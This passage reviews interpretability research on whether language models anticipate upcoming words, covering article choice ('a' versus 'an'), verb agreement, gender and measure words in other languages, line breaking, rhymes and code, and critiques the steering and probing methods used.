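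This is a smaller concern here because Kim and Lee steer in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues found the problem mainly inside MLPs, whose hidden layers have many directions with no effect on the output, and they argue that the residual stream is less prone to it.

They are also less exposed to a problem that Tanyel and Ayvaz find in directions trained specifically to change the answer. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, one such direction in the last state moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole state did, and most of this excess came from the training objective. FutureLens is trained to predict the following word, so its training doesn't reward flipping the article. A high flip rate still doesn't prove that **s** isolates the sound of the expected word.

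Kim and Lee describe FutureLens as an auxiliary probe that gives only a limited account of what the model computes, and they say they haven't identified the exact computations that lead to the choice of article. When they call the models' behavior "rule-like", they mean only that it extends to new words, not that the models contain a symbolic rule. They leave out models that read text as bytes and models that process speech.

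### Using a sound and reporting it

People who know that "hour" takes "an" can usually also say that it starts with a vowel sound. To test whether the models also use **d** to answer such questions, Kim and Lee put the invented words into a new prompt. One version asked whether the noun begins with a consonant sound, another asked whether it begins with a vowel sound, and both allowed only "yes" or "no".

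If the models used **d** to answer, a higher vowel score should have made "yes" more likely for the vowel question and less likely for the consonant question. The effects on the answers were weak and inconsistent, even though the same changes had strongly shifted the article. Kim and Lee suggest that the two abilities come from different evidence in the training text. A model can learn articles by seeing which form comes before each word, but it learns to talk about sounds from descriptions of pronunciation. This would also fit the possibility that **d** mainly records which words follow "an".

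The gap could arise because the models answer these questions poorly even for real words. The paper doesn't report their accuracy on real words. If a model with 1 to 3 billion parameters can't reliably say that "apple" starts with a vowel sound, its failure on invented words reveals little about **d**. The invented words also have no spelling, and a model might use spelling to answer a question about a real word.

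Direct questions are a poor measure of a language model's knowledge of language. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, found that asking models for linguistic judgments generally gave worse results than reading the probabilities directly. They warn that failing such questions doesn't prove that a model lacks a linguistic generalisation. Song (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, examined 21 open models and found no evidence that a model's answers about language predict its own probabilities better than they predict those of a nearly identical model. That study covered grammar and word prediction, so a similar gap for sound would not be surprising.

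Sound information in embeddings can still affect how a model answers some explicit requests. McLaughlin and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-1B for words that rhyme with "leet" and shifted the embedding of "leet" from its own vowel toward the vowel in "let". As they increased the shift, the model tended to switch to words with the new vowel. They learned their directions from a pronunciation dictionary and changed a real word, whereas Kim and Lee based their direction on articles and applied it to invented words. A model can also answer a rhyme request by producing a similar-sounding word, without describing the sound. Using the dictionary-based directions in the yes-or-no questions would help show whether the models can't report sounds at all or whether **d** is the wrong direction to change.

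## How the ability varies with model size and training

Kim and Lee found that models with only 1 to 3 billion parameters can predict the following word before they write the article. But Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning emerges as models get larger, because Qwen-3 models choose articles reliably only at 14 billion parameters or more. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning a universal mechanism and report it in every model they tested, down to 1 billion parameters. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in how the studies measure success.

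### How often each Qwen-3 model chooses correctly

All the Qwen-3 models have a recall above 80 per cent for "a". This is easy to achieve, since a model that always wrote "a" would score 100 per cent. The differences between models appear in their recall for "an", and the number of active noun features roughly follows that recall.

| Qwen-3 model | Recall of "an" | Noun features active when it correctly writes "an" | Noun features active when it wrongly writes "a" |
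|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | 0, since they always write "a" | no such cases | very few |
| 4B and 8B | rises smoothly with size | many | far fewer |
| 14B | above 80% | many | slightly fewer |

The threshold of 14 billion parameters is approximate. Hanna and Ameisen tested no models between 8 and 14 billion parameters, so recall could pass 80 per cent anywhere in that range, and the 80 per cent cutoff is arbitrary. The threshold also applies to one family of models and one set of descriptions. GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, wrote "an" when the prompt already contained "apple", whereas the Qwen-3 model with 1.7 billion parameters never wrote "an" on these descriptions.

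### Whether the smaller models know the noun

A model might write "a" where "an accountant" is expected because it can't produce the word for someone who handles financial records. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct article and recorded the next word. Models above 4 billion parameters wrote the expected noun more than 80 per cent of the time, and smaller ones generally did so more than 60 per cent of the time. The 8-billion-parameter model can therefore produce most of the nouns, but it still often chooses the wrong article.

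This rules out an inability to produce the noun as the main explanation, but it doesn't show that the model was already predicting that noun before the article. Supplying "an" removes every competing noun that begins with a consonant. In the invented bookkeeping example, "accountant" has a probability of .40 before the article and .89 after "an". A model with those probabilities would pass the noun test, but its top choice of article would still be "a", which Hanna and Ameisen would count as a failure. The mistake, if it is one, would be assigning too much probability to "bookkeeper" and "cashier".

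When given the wrong article, even the best models wrote the expected noun in only 30 to 40 per cent of cases. This is still far above chance, because almost any word could have come next. For a model to write "accountant" directly after "a", its tendency to choose that noun must be strong enough to override the grammar.

This second test also shows what the two smallest models write after their own mistakes. They always write "a", so supplying "a" when the expected noun takes "an" gives them the article they would have chosen anyway. In most of those cases, they then wrote a word other than the expected noun. If that word was a suitable alternative such as "bookkeeper", the phrase was good English, and the only fault was the mismatch with the expected noun. The overall scores don't separate suitable alternatives from nonsense.

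A similar test on "is" and "are" is more conclusive because each arithmetic problem has only one answer. In this test, the smaller models write the correct number even after the wrong verb, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog". They have the information needed to choose the verb but don't use it in time.

### What makes a circuit "nascent"

Hanna and Ameisen call the circuits in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models "nascent", meaning that the parts are there but don't reliably produce the right article. They suggest that such a circuit could fail because the model lacks features for the noun, activates them too weakly, or lacks connections from them to the features that promote "a" or "an".

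The feature counts in the table point to the first problem. Boosting the noun features works, which suggests that the connections are mostly in place.

However, the count covers only the expected noun. If the 4-billion-parameter model is going to write "bookkeeper" instead of "accountant", it will have few active features for "accountant" and will correctly write "a". The circuit could therefore be working properly in the failed cases, despite the low count. Researchers could check this by counting the features for other likely nouns on the same prompts.

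The two smallest models have very few active noun features at "is", even though they often produce the expected noun after the correct article. They may not choose the noun until the article is in the text. If so, small and large models would differ in when they choose the noun, rather than in how strongly they prefer "a". Alternatively, the small models may have noun features that the transcoders miss.

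Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning appears late because it is hard to learn. A model has to represent the later word and learn, separately for each kind of task, how that word constrains the words before it. They expect a model to do this only after it has used up simpler ways to reduce its loss.

Predicting "an" better can reduce a model's loss only slightly. In the text that Miller and Neo used, "an" made up 12,000 of about 10 million tokens. If anticipating the noun saved 1.48 nats on each of them, as in the earlier example where "an" was almost certain, the average saving would be less than 0.002 nats per token. GPT-2's total loss is 3.28 nats per token. A small model can probably reduce its loss more by using its limited capacity in many other ways.

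### Steering 23 models toward a different answer

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen-3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of each model, except the largest Qwen-3, which has no public base version.

They built their questions around 20 common nouns, paired so that one takes "an" and the other takes "a", such as "eye" and "heart" or "elephant" and "whale". They steered in both directions, which makes 20 ordered pairs. Each noun had 18 suggestive questions meant to elicit it, 13 for computing the steering vector and 5 for testing. Each pair also had 7 neutral questions that either noun could answer, such as "What large mammal is endangered?" Two solved examples came before every question, one with the answer "a bicycle" and the other with "an airplane", so the prompt showed both articles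 equally. In Hanna and Ameisen's prompts, by contrast, about three in four of the examples contain "a".

The steering vector was the scaled difference between the average activations on the two nouns' questions. They added it at one layer and one token near the end of the question, before the model began its answer. They tried the last word, the question mark and the token after it, across the middle 80 per cent of layers, and reported the best combination of token and layer for each model. The last word usually worked best, but for Llama and Qwen models on neutral questions the question mark did. They don't describe using a separate set of questions to choose the token and layer, so the reported effects may be somewhat too large.

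Steering made the target noun more frequent and shifted the articles to match it in all 23 models. When the target was "heart", for example, the models used "a" more and "an" less. The models come from 12 separately named sizes and families. If steering had no effect, the chance of all 12 moving in the expected direction would be about 1 in 4,000.

The size of the shift depended on the type of question. On suggestive questions, the target noun appeared much less often than on questions written for it, so steering usually failed to turn a question about eyes into one about hearts. Steering worked better on neutral questions. Maar and colleagues plot the shifts for each model but set no minimum shift for planning, so even a modest change in the right direction counts as evidence. The noun score is also slightly loose because it counts the target inside longer words, such as "ear" in "heart"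 or "bear".

### What the steering shows about planning

The results show that information at the end of the question affects both the article and the noun, but not that the model chooses the article because of the noun. The steering vector includes everything that differs on average between "eye" and "heart" questions. If the model already favours "an" at the end of the "eye" questions, the vector includes that preference, so steering could change the article directly, and the new article would then make the matching noun more likely.

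Steering between nouns that take the same article, such as "elephant" and "owl", would help to separate these effects, because the noun should change while the article stays the same. Researchers could then compare vectors from many such pairs with vectors from pairs whose nouns take different articles, and remove whatever part encodes only the article.

Alternatively, the vector may change how the model represents the question's topic. Adding it at the last word could make a question about eyes resemble one about hearts. The model would then answer the altered question as usual, perhaps without computing the noun until it reaches "Answer:". If the noun affects the article, this would still be anticipation, but the model would not have planned the answer by the end of the question. Hanna and Ameisen's interventions are better evidence about the mechanism because they alter features for the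 noun at the token just before the article.

Maar and colleagues report that planning is weaker in smaller models and consider this consistent with Hanna and Ameisen's conclusion. Some of the apparent weakness could come from the method. In their rhyming experiments with Gemma 3, less capable models needed more examples to produce a good steering vector, while the most capable ones sometimes needed only one pair. Thirteen questions per noun may therefore give a less accurate vector for a small model and make its planning look weaker than it is.

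### Why a shift can appear long before correct choices

The upcoming noun can affect the probability of "an" without making "an" the model's top choice. Suppose every model generally prefers "a" by 3 logits, and the upcoming noun shifts the difference by some amount toward the correct article. The following values are invented.

| Effect of the noun, in logits | P("an") when the noun takes "a" | P("an") when the noun takes "an" | Difference | Top choice when the noun takes "an" |
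|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .05 | .05 | 0 | a |
| 1 | .02 | .12 | .10 | a |
| 2 | .01 | .27 | .26 | a |
| 4 | .001 | .73 | .73 | an |

Hanna and Ameisen's recall would be zero in the first three rows, although the noun has no effect in the first row and a considerable one in the third. A test that counts only top choices can therefore make a gradual increase in the noun's effect look like an ability that appears suddenly. Maar and colleagues count how often each article appears in generated answers, and they seem to have sampled many answers per question, as they did for rhymes, so their method could detect the effect in the second and third rows.

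The choice of test items adds to the difference. Maar and colleagues kept only questions that at least two of three models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters answered correctly, so the questions are easy for fairly small models. Hanna and Ameisen removed vague descriptions but didn't require any model to succeed on the rest.

Kim and Lee's filter was stricter because it kept only passages where the model got both the article and the following word right. Half of their 100,000 passages for each model contained "an", so even Gemma-3-1B must have correctly made "an" its top choice about 50,000 times. Small models can clearly write "an" in the right place, but the passages came from Wikipedia, which is full of phrases like "is an American". The filter also removed the model's failures, so the results show that a forecast exists when a small model succeeds but don't measure how often it succeeds.

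The lower limit of 1 billion parameters is the size of the smallest model that Maar and colleagues tested, so their results can't show whether planning begins there or in still smaller models. Their project page on Manifund, a site for funding research, listed Qwen-3 models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters only. If they kept to that plan, they didn't test the two Qwen-3 models that always write "a", and the difference between the two studies at small sizes could come partly from the model family.

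Nouns most likely already influence the article in models with about 1 billion parameters, but on many prompts their influence is too weak to overcome the preference for "a". Hanna and Ameisen's boosting experiment supports this, because strengthening the noun features produced only a slightly greater gain in the larger models. If so, it is fair to say that reliable article choice "emerges with scale" in Qwen-3, although the noun's influence is already present in smaller models.

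Researchers could test this without steering by measuring the logit of "an" minus the logit of "a" on two prompts, one that calls for "an" and one that calls for "a", and checking which prompt has the higher difference. If the upcoming noun had no effect on a model's choice of article, the model would rank such pairs correctly half the time. Every other model in the invented table would always rank them correctly, however strong its general preference for "a". If Qwen-3 0.6B scored close to 50 per cent, that would be good evidence that the smallest models lack the ability.

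### Base and instruction-tuned models

Hanna and Ameisen also ran the base versions of their five models, without instruction tuning. The base models' recall of "a" was similar to that of the tuned models, but from 1.7 billion parameters upward their recall of "an" was slightly higher. The base model with 1.7 billion parameters must therefore write "an" at least occasionally, whereas the tuned version never does, so size alone doesn't determine whether a model passes this test.

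Hanna and Ameisen attribute the difference to the training data, since unfinished sentences look more like the text that base models learn from. The format may also put the tuned models at a disadvantage. They had to continue an unfinished sentence presented as a user's message, but they have mostly learned to reply to messages. The tuned models did much better than the base ones on the "is" and "are" task, which involves arithmetic, and Hanna and Ameisen point out that instruction tuning places particular emphasis on mathematics.

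These results don't support a general claim that tuning improves planning. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output could encourage planning, because the model then has to continue from its own earlier choices. This is plausible, but the results for "a" and "an" show no evidence of it.

Maar and colleagues suggest that tuning boosts planning in question answering, because steering had a stronger effect on tuned models when the questions were neutral. Suggestive questions showed no clear pattern. But tuning could produce the same result by making the model's probabilities more extreme. Suppose steering moves the logit difference between two answers from −1 to +1 in a base model, which raises the target's probability from .27 to .73. If tuning doubles every logit difference, the same steering moves it from −2 to +2, and the probability rises from .12 to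 .88. The tuned model appears to respond much more, although the relation between the question and the answer hasn't changed. This effect is greatest when the two answers are almost equally likely, as on neutral questions.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning* (2025) supports a smaller role for tuning. After comparing the base and tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B on short programming problems and a poem, it concludes that tuning refines planning that the base model already does. It also disputes that planning is universal. Gemma-2-2B improvised the poem, while Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model, planned its rhyme on the same task. On the programming problems, Gemma-2-2B switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next. The poem result doesn't directly contradict the article results, since a rhyme has to be planned much further ahead, but it is a good reason not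 to infer from success in one task that a model of the same size plans in others.

### Larger and newer models

There appear to be no published figures for recall of "an" in models above 32 billion parameters, or in any of the leading models of 2026. Maar and colleagues planned to include Llama-3.3-70B, but it isn't in their published set. Kim and Lee steered that model's choice of article, but they didn't measure how often it chooses correctly without steering.

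If the trend in Qwen-3 continues, larger models should do well on Hanna and Ameisen's descriptions. But recall is already above 80 per cent at 14 billion parameters, so this test can't show much further improvement. Harder descriptions with rarer nouns would be more informative, as would measuring how much the noun changes the odds of "an" versus "a".

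## Other constructions, other languages and ordinary text

"A" and "an" make up only a small part of English text. "An" accounted for 12,000 of the 10 million tokens in Miller and Neo's sample, so if "a" is about four times as common, the two together account for roughly 0.6 per cent. But other short words also depend on what follows them. We write "there is" before "one dog" and "there are" before "two dogs", "much" before "water" and "many" before "bottles", "in" before "January" and "on" before "Monday". Researchers have tested a few such cases in English and other languages, and have looked for anticipation over longer distances.

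### "There is" and "there are"

Hanna and Ameisen used a program to generate 360 subtraction problems about animals. One reads "At first there were 2 cats. Then, 1 went away. Now, there", and the model has to repeat and complete it. The verb depends on how many animals are left, but the model writes it before the number. The problems use numbers from 1 to 9 and ten kinds of animal. If the set contains every combination, the answer is 1 in 80 of the 360 problems, so the correct verb in those is "is".

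All the Qwen-3 models do well on "are". The two smallest fail on "is", the 4-billion-parameter model scores just below chance, and those with 8 billion parameters or more are always right. Choosing "is" correctly therefore takes a smaller model than choosing "an" correctly, which only the 14-billion-parameter model does more than 80 per cent of the time. The difference may come from the test items, since a subtraction problem has only one right answer.

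The mechanism looks similar to the one for articles. Features for the number 1 activate features that promote "is". Removing the number features made "is" less likely, and boosting them made it more likely. Neither change affected "are".

The models have the most features for 1, fewer for 2 and 3, and fewer still for larger numbers. Hanna and Ameisen can't tell whether the models represent small numbers differently or the transcoders miss features for larger ones. This complicates the comparison between "is" and "are", because "is" always goes with 1. The interventions may have left "are" unchanged because the model writes it by default, or because there were few features to change.

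The largest models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also adjust the number to fit the verb. When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, these models often gave the wrong number, unlike the smaller models. After a wrong "is", they tended to write "1" even when more than one animal was left. The 8-billion-parameter model apparently chooses the verb to fit the number but doesn't change the number to fit the verb, so a model can learn these two abilities separately.

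### Spanish gender and Chinese measure words

Spanish nouns are masculine or feminine, and the definite article is "el" or "la" to match. Hanna and Ameisen used 411 Spanish descriptions, 223 for nouns that take "el" and 188 for nouns that take "la". Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the descriptions in the same style as the English ones, and the researchers then checked them. For example, a description of a sea animal with eight tentacles should lead to "el pulpo", the octopus.

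Recall of "la" rose with model size but never passed 60 per cent. Recall of "el" was generally high, though no model was perfect. Few features for the expected noun were active, and changing them had little effect on the article. Those that were active often represented the English noun. English nouns have no grammatical gender, so a feature for "octopus" doesn't contain the gender of "pulpo", and the model still has to retrieve the Spanish word or its gender. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen-3 is weak in languages other than English and Chinese. The failure is therefore poor evidence about whether models in general can anticipate gender.

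Hanna and Ameisen also tested models in Chinese, in which a number needs a measure word before the noun, much as English speakers say "two loaves of bread". The measure word depends on the noun, and horses, cows, birds and paintings all take different ones. They wrote ten sentences that stop just before the measure word, including one about four knights riding four horses. They chose sentences on which the larger models gave the expected word, so the test can't measure how often models choose correctly.

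It does include a better intervention than the one for English articles. The researchers weakened the features for one sentence's noun, strengthened those for another's, and checked whether the measure word changed to match the new noun. For example, in the sentence about knights, features for "bird" could replace those for "horse". Disrupting the model in a general way would be unlikely to produce the correct measure word out of ten.

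The success rate rose from 20 per cent in the smallest model to 52.2 per cent in the largest, which matches 47 successes in 90 possible swaps. Part of the 20 per cent may come from pairs for which a small model used the same measure word anyway. When the researchers scored the swaps against the standard measure words instead of the models' own choices, the smaller models did worse and the improvement with size was clearer.

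When later features could not respond to the change, the effect was about half as large, so some of the noun's influence on the measure word seems to be direct. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that certain measure words are close in meaning to their nouns, so a feature for the noun also promotes the measure word. The experiment is good evidence that an expected noun can affect an earlier word outside English, but ten sentences can't show how widely this applies.

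### French and Italian articles

Kim and Lee had more success in French and Italian, perhaps because they used Lucie-7B and Minerva-7B, models designed with those languages in mind. The French definite article is "le" or "la" before a consonant sound and "l'" before a vowel sound, as in "le livre" and "l'école". The Italian masculine indefinite article is usually "un", as in "un libro", but becomes "uno" before certain consonants and clusters, as in "uno studente", so the choice depends on a different sound distinction from the one in English.

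They repeated their English experiments on forecasting and steering. A forecast again counts as correct if the following word is among the map's top five predictions.

| Language and model | Correct forecast before an article | Correct forecast before a random word | Articles changed by steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, Llama-3.3-70B | 81.8% | 45.1% | 86.1% |
| French, Lucie-7B | 94.8% | 57.0% | 74.9% |
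| Italian, Minerva-7B | 91.4% | 36.9% | 66.3% |

The forecasts are at least as accurate as in English, but steering works less well. The French scores may be high partly because a definite article often introduces something the text has already mentioned, which makes the noun easier to predict. The French set-up also differs slightly, because Lucie splits "l'" into two tokens and Kim and Lee had to line up the examples just before the noun.

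Steering has the same weakness here as in English, because the reported changes in both languages come from the final layer and may bypass any forecast of the following word. The results show that information about that word is available, but they are weaker evidence that the model uses the word's sound.

The French experiment also does not test gender, because it treats "le" and "la" as one class. A model could do well on it without anticipating whether the noun is masculine or feminine, which the Spanish test required.

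Kim and Lee also tested Korean and Turkish, where the model doesn't have to anticipate the noun because it is already in the text when the model chooses the particle or ending. In Korean, the particle that marks an object follows its noun and has one form after a consonant and another after a vowel. In Turkish, the ending that means "at" or "in" has to match the vowel before it, as in "evde" (at home) and "okulda" (at school).

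The models still passed the test with invented words in both languages. Changing one component of the invented noun's embedding changed the ending, so a model can pass this test without anticipating later words.

### Breaking a line before a long word

Anticipation can also affect line breaks. Much of the text that models learn from, including source code, old emails and court rulings, has lines of limited width. To break these lines in the right place, a model has to predict whether the next word will fit.

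Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, decides when to start a new line. One of their prompts has lines of up to 50 characters and ends with a question about the name of the element with atomic number 13. The last line has 42 characters. "Aluminum" needs ten more, counting the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model should start a new line. If the question is about atomic number 50 instead, the answer is "tin", which fits.

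The model estimates how many characters the current line contains and how long the earlier lines were, and combines the two to estimate the space left. It then combines this with information about the next word. The rule is

break the line if length of next word > characters remaining

On the aluminum prompt, a feature that promotes "aluminum" and another that detects the approaching end of the line both activate a "break predictor" feature. This raises the probability of a line break and lowers that of "aluminum". Other features have the opposite effect when the next word will only just fit.

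Near the end of the network, the model represents the length of the next word and the remaining space in almost perpendicular directions, so a simple boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. A classifier based on this boundary reached an AUC of 0.91, which means that it ranks a random place where a line should break above a random place where it shouldn't 91 per cent of the time. Some of its errors come from the model's wrong predictions of the next word.

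Gurnee and colleagues also changed the model's estimate of the remaining space, and the probability of a line break changed with it. The evidence for the role of the next word is somewhat weaker because it comes mainly from the circuit and the geometry. Swapping the "aluminum" feature for one that promotes "tin" would test that role directly.

Gurnee and colleagues found no sign that Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts a line break by adding up the probabilities of all the next words that are too long to fit on the line. That method would be the counterpart of adding up the probabilities of the nouns that take "an". The researchers compared the model's predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the same text without line breaks, and the two sets of probabilities were quite different.

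Whether to break a line, like the choice of article, depends on the next word. But line breaking involves no grammar, and the model combines the expected word with a running count of characters. So models probably learn to use the next word wherever that improves their predictions in common kinds of text. Gurnee and colleagues note that even tiny models can break lines correctly given enough context, but examined the mechanism only in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

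### Rhymes at the end of the next line

A rhyming couplet requires a model to look further ahead. The second line has to end with a word that rhymes with the last word of the first, and a good writer prepares for that word earlier in the line. Researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, which led Hanna and Ameisen to test whether Qwen-3 does too.

The researchers gave the models the opening lines of 985 couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60 per cent with an exact rhyme and about 80 per cent with at least a matching vowel. Its circuits suggest that it starts the second line with little preparation for the rhyme. Near the end of the line, features that detect this position cause the model to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound it has to match. When the researchers activated these features early, all but the smallest model produced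 the rhyme more than two tokens too early. When the researchers suppressed the features, these larger models rhymed on less than 20 per cent of the couplets they had originally completed correctly.

To test for planning, the researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The two largest models tested, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, then produced the new rhyme in about 40 per cent of cases. This meets the condition for forward planning because the features affect a word several tokens later.

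Backward planning would also require the model to choose the words in between to suit the new rhyme. Steering changed those words, and in the larger models it changed them more than random sampling would. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the original and steered lines and had the steered model complete each. It produced the new rhyme about equally often after either line, so the steered line was no better suited to that rhyme.

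Without steering, the models produced the original rhyme in nearly 60 per cent of cases after the altered line and nearly always after the original line. The researchers had selected couplets that the models originally rhymed correctly, which inflates the score for the original line, so the gap may not mean that the altered line suits the old rhyme less well.

The test could miss some planning because it accepts any word with the right sound. A model steered toward "night" might write a line that leads naturally to "night", while the original line could still end with "light", and both would count as successes. The 14-billion-parameter model occasionally had a feature for one particular word before the end, such as "night" just before it wrote "in the night". This is planning over a phrase, which is closer to the distance between an article and its noun than to the length of a whole line.

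*Where's the Plan?* examines where such information is located in 14 models from three families. It uses probes trained to predict the rhyming word from the line break, on average eight tokens before the model wrote it. In the largest model of each family, these probes did better than probes at the first word of the second line. Among the smaller models, only the Gemma-3 models showed a clear difference.

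The researchers then took pairs of first lines with different endings, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied activations from one run into the other. If the model used the copied information, its second line should rhyme with the other ending. These are the results of copying every layer at one position:

| Model | New rhyme after copying the last word | New rhyme after copying the line break |
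|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. Around layer 30, the information that determines the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break, mostly through five attention heads. Copying only what these heads passed from the last word produced the new rhyme 57 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for replacing everything at the line break in the best single layer.

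Even in Gemma-3-27B, this shows that the model plans ahead for a sound, not that it adapts the rest of the line to suit a chosen word. The experiments also used only five pairs of lines, and success varied widely between them. The other models seem to look back at the rhyme word when a rhyme is needed, which agrees with the circuits in Qwen-3. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B.

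### Later sentences and computer programs

The evidence is weaker still for the story animals in Hanna and Ameisen's experiments, where the preceding words do little to limit which animal can follow. Copying activations from another prompt changed the animal in under 30 per cent of cases, and changed it to the other prompt's animal much less often.

Computer code is more constrained, because an early choice can determine whether a program works. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) tests Gemma-2-2B for planning on 60 short programming problems. The paper counts the model as planning if a feature promotes a later token, and suppressing that feature early changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the later token. If the feature matters only just before the later token, the paper calls the behaviour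 improvisation.

Their most convincing example is a problem that asks for the largest number one can form from a list of digits. The model writes "digits" and then calls "sort" on it. A feature for "sort" is already active before the model writes "digits", though the distance is again very short. Suppressing that feature makes the model begin with "max" and write a program that fails.

Two other examples span more tokens but are less persuasive. In one, the model writes a comma in a sorting command, apparently because a 1 must follow eight tokens later. In the other, it opens a bracket because a formula for tetrahedral numbers will need a 2. Nainani and colleagues trace both plans back to features in the first layer, where the model has had little chance to combine information from different words. The second plan supposedly begins at the word "find" in the instructions, which probably comes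 before the text that specifies which number to find. Such a feature may affect the program without representing a plan for that formula.

The model's switching between planning and improvisation doesn't conflict with the results on articles, because this definition excludes the simplest article case. When "accountant" directly follows "an", there is no token between them that suppressing a feature for "accountant" could change.

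### How common anticipation is in ordinary text

Most of these experiments use text where looking ahead helps. For comparison, *Where's the Plan?* took 1,200 passages from the Pile, had three models continue them, and trained linear probes to predict tokens at different distances ahead. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens, the probes did no better than a baseline based only on token frequency.

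This is some evidence that models don't routinely represent particular words that far ahead. But the probes were trained on only 1,000 passages and had to choose among more than 100,000 tokens, so they could easily have missed weaker information. They also tested only for exact tokens, and a model might represent that a paragraph is about to turn to money without representing which word will come eighth. Accuracy was still above the baseline at two tokens ahead, the distance that matters for choosing an article.

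Kim and Lee found a higher figure for that distance when they tested randomly chosen words. In the three models in the table above, the map's top five predictions included the word after the chosen word in 37 to 57 per cent of cases. Models therefore often have information about the word after next even when the next word doesn't depend on it. Wu and colleagues' breadcrumbs explanation would predict this, because information that helps with the present token often helps with later ones too.

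These percentages show that the information is present, but not that it affects the next token, so they don't measure how often models anticipate. At many positions the information couldn't have much effect, because the same next token would suit almost any continuation.

Kim and Lee also filtered their samples, keeping only places where the model's top prediction was correct for two tokens in a row, including in the random-word control. Suppose 200 of 1,000 positions in ordinary text pass this filter, and the map is right in 90 per cent of them, or 180. Nothing is known about the other 800, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 18 to 98 per cent. It is probably well below 90, since forecasts are worse where the text is less predictable, but the filtered sample can't show by how much.

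Other studies have similar gaps. Hanna and Ameisen traced rhyming circuits only for couplets that the model completed successfully. Nainani and colleagues used the first 60 programming problems that the tuned model solved. Selecting successes is a sensible way to study how a mechanism works, but the mechanism is more likely to be present and effective in those cases.

Models with several billion parameters probably anticipate the word after the one they are writing routinely when that later word is predictable and the current token depends on it. The results for articles, verbs, measure words and line breaks all support this. These conditions probably hold in a few per cent of ordinary English text, although this is a guess based on how common the relevant words are. Anticipation will change the model's top choice less often, because the default form is usually right.

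Planning across a whole line or sentence appears much rarer in the open models tested so far. This may not hold for current systems, because those models are considerably weaker than the leading ones of 2026, and both Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B showed more long-distance planning than most of the others.

A proper count would start with randomly chosen positions in ordinary text and keep the ones where the model predicts badly. At each position, researchers would sample many continuations to find which words the model might write later, rather than rely on one expected answer. They would then remove the features for those words there and measure how much the probabilities of the next token changed. As a control, they would remove equally strong features for unrelated words. A position would count only if the change exceeded the control's by a margin set in advance.

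Testing every feature separately would take too much computation. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each, so a prompt of 100 tokens would need about 42 million tests. Nainani and colleagues give 4.2 million, which seems to be a slip. Their method first finds the circuit for the next token and then tests groups of features together, which reduces the number of tests by a factor of about 10,000.

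A sample of 1,000 positions would be enough for a first estimate. Computing a circuit for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model takes a minute or two, so the whole sample would take 17 to 33 hours, plus the time for the interventions. If 5 per cent of the positions showed anticipation, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points. The true rate could be higher, because transcoders miss some features and the test would count only influence that passes through the features they find.

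## Whether the model commits to one word or weighs several

In the larger Qwen-3 models, features for an expected noun affect the article. This could happen because the model has chosen "accountant" or because it is weighing "accountant" against other nouns. The two accounts lead to different expectations in four kinds of test:

| Test | The model has committed to "accountant" | The model is weighing several nouns |
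|---|---|---|
| Supply "a" in place of "an" | It still tries to write "accountant" | It moves to a noun that fits, such as "bookkeeper" |
| Look for nouns that affect the article | Only "accountant" does | Several do |
| Remove the features for "bookkeeper" | The article's probabilities stay the same | "An" becomes more likely |
| Use a context where "accountant" leads but most of the weight is on nouns that take "a" | "An" has the higher probability | "A" has the higher probability |

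The answer may also depend on when researchers examine the model. A model could represent several candidate nouns in its middle layers and narrow them to one before the last layer. It could also keep several candidates until it has written the article.

### Supplying the wrong article or verb

When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong article, the best Qwen-3 models still wrote the expected noun in 30 to 40 per cent of cases. This happened with nouns that take "a" as well as nouns that take "an", so a tolerance for "a" before vowels can't fully explain it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that a model can plan for a word so strongly that it writes the word even when the result is ungrammatical.

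A model that had already chosen a noun would probably keep it after the wrong article, so persistence suggests a plan, but a model still weighing several nouns could also persist. Suppose that a wrong article cuts a noun's weight to a twentieth, and that the model then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If "accountant" starts at .98 and "bookkeeper" at .02, "accountant" still has a probability of .71 after "a". In the earlier example with five nouns, where "accountant" starts at .40 and "bookkeeper" at .30, the same rule leaves "accountant" with about .03 and "bookkeeper" with .52. The model weighs its candidates the same way in both cases, but it keeps "accountant" in the first and switches to "bookkeeper" in the second.

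Persistence therefore depends on how much more probable the expected noun is than the alternatives, and on how strongly the model penalizes nouns that don't match the article. A model that penalized mismatches only weakly would persist often, whether or not it had planned the noun. If the wrong article cut a noun's weight to a thousandth of its original value, the probability of "accountant" would fall from .98 to about .05.

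The scoring may also understate how often the model persists with a noun. Hanna and Ameisen check whether the next word is the expected noun, so a model that continues "a" with "certified accountant" seems to count as having dropped it. Letting the model finish the phrase would give a fairer count. It still wouldn't show whether the model commits to one word or weighs several, because a model that weighs several may have given weight to "a certified accountant" from the start. In the version of the example where a quarter of the writers who mean "accountant" use that phrase, the phrase has a probability of .15 once "a" is in the text.

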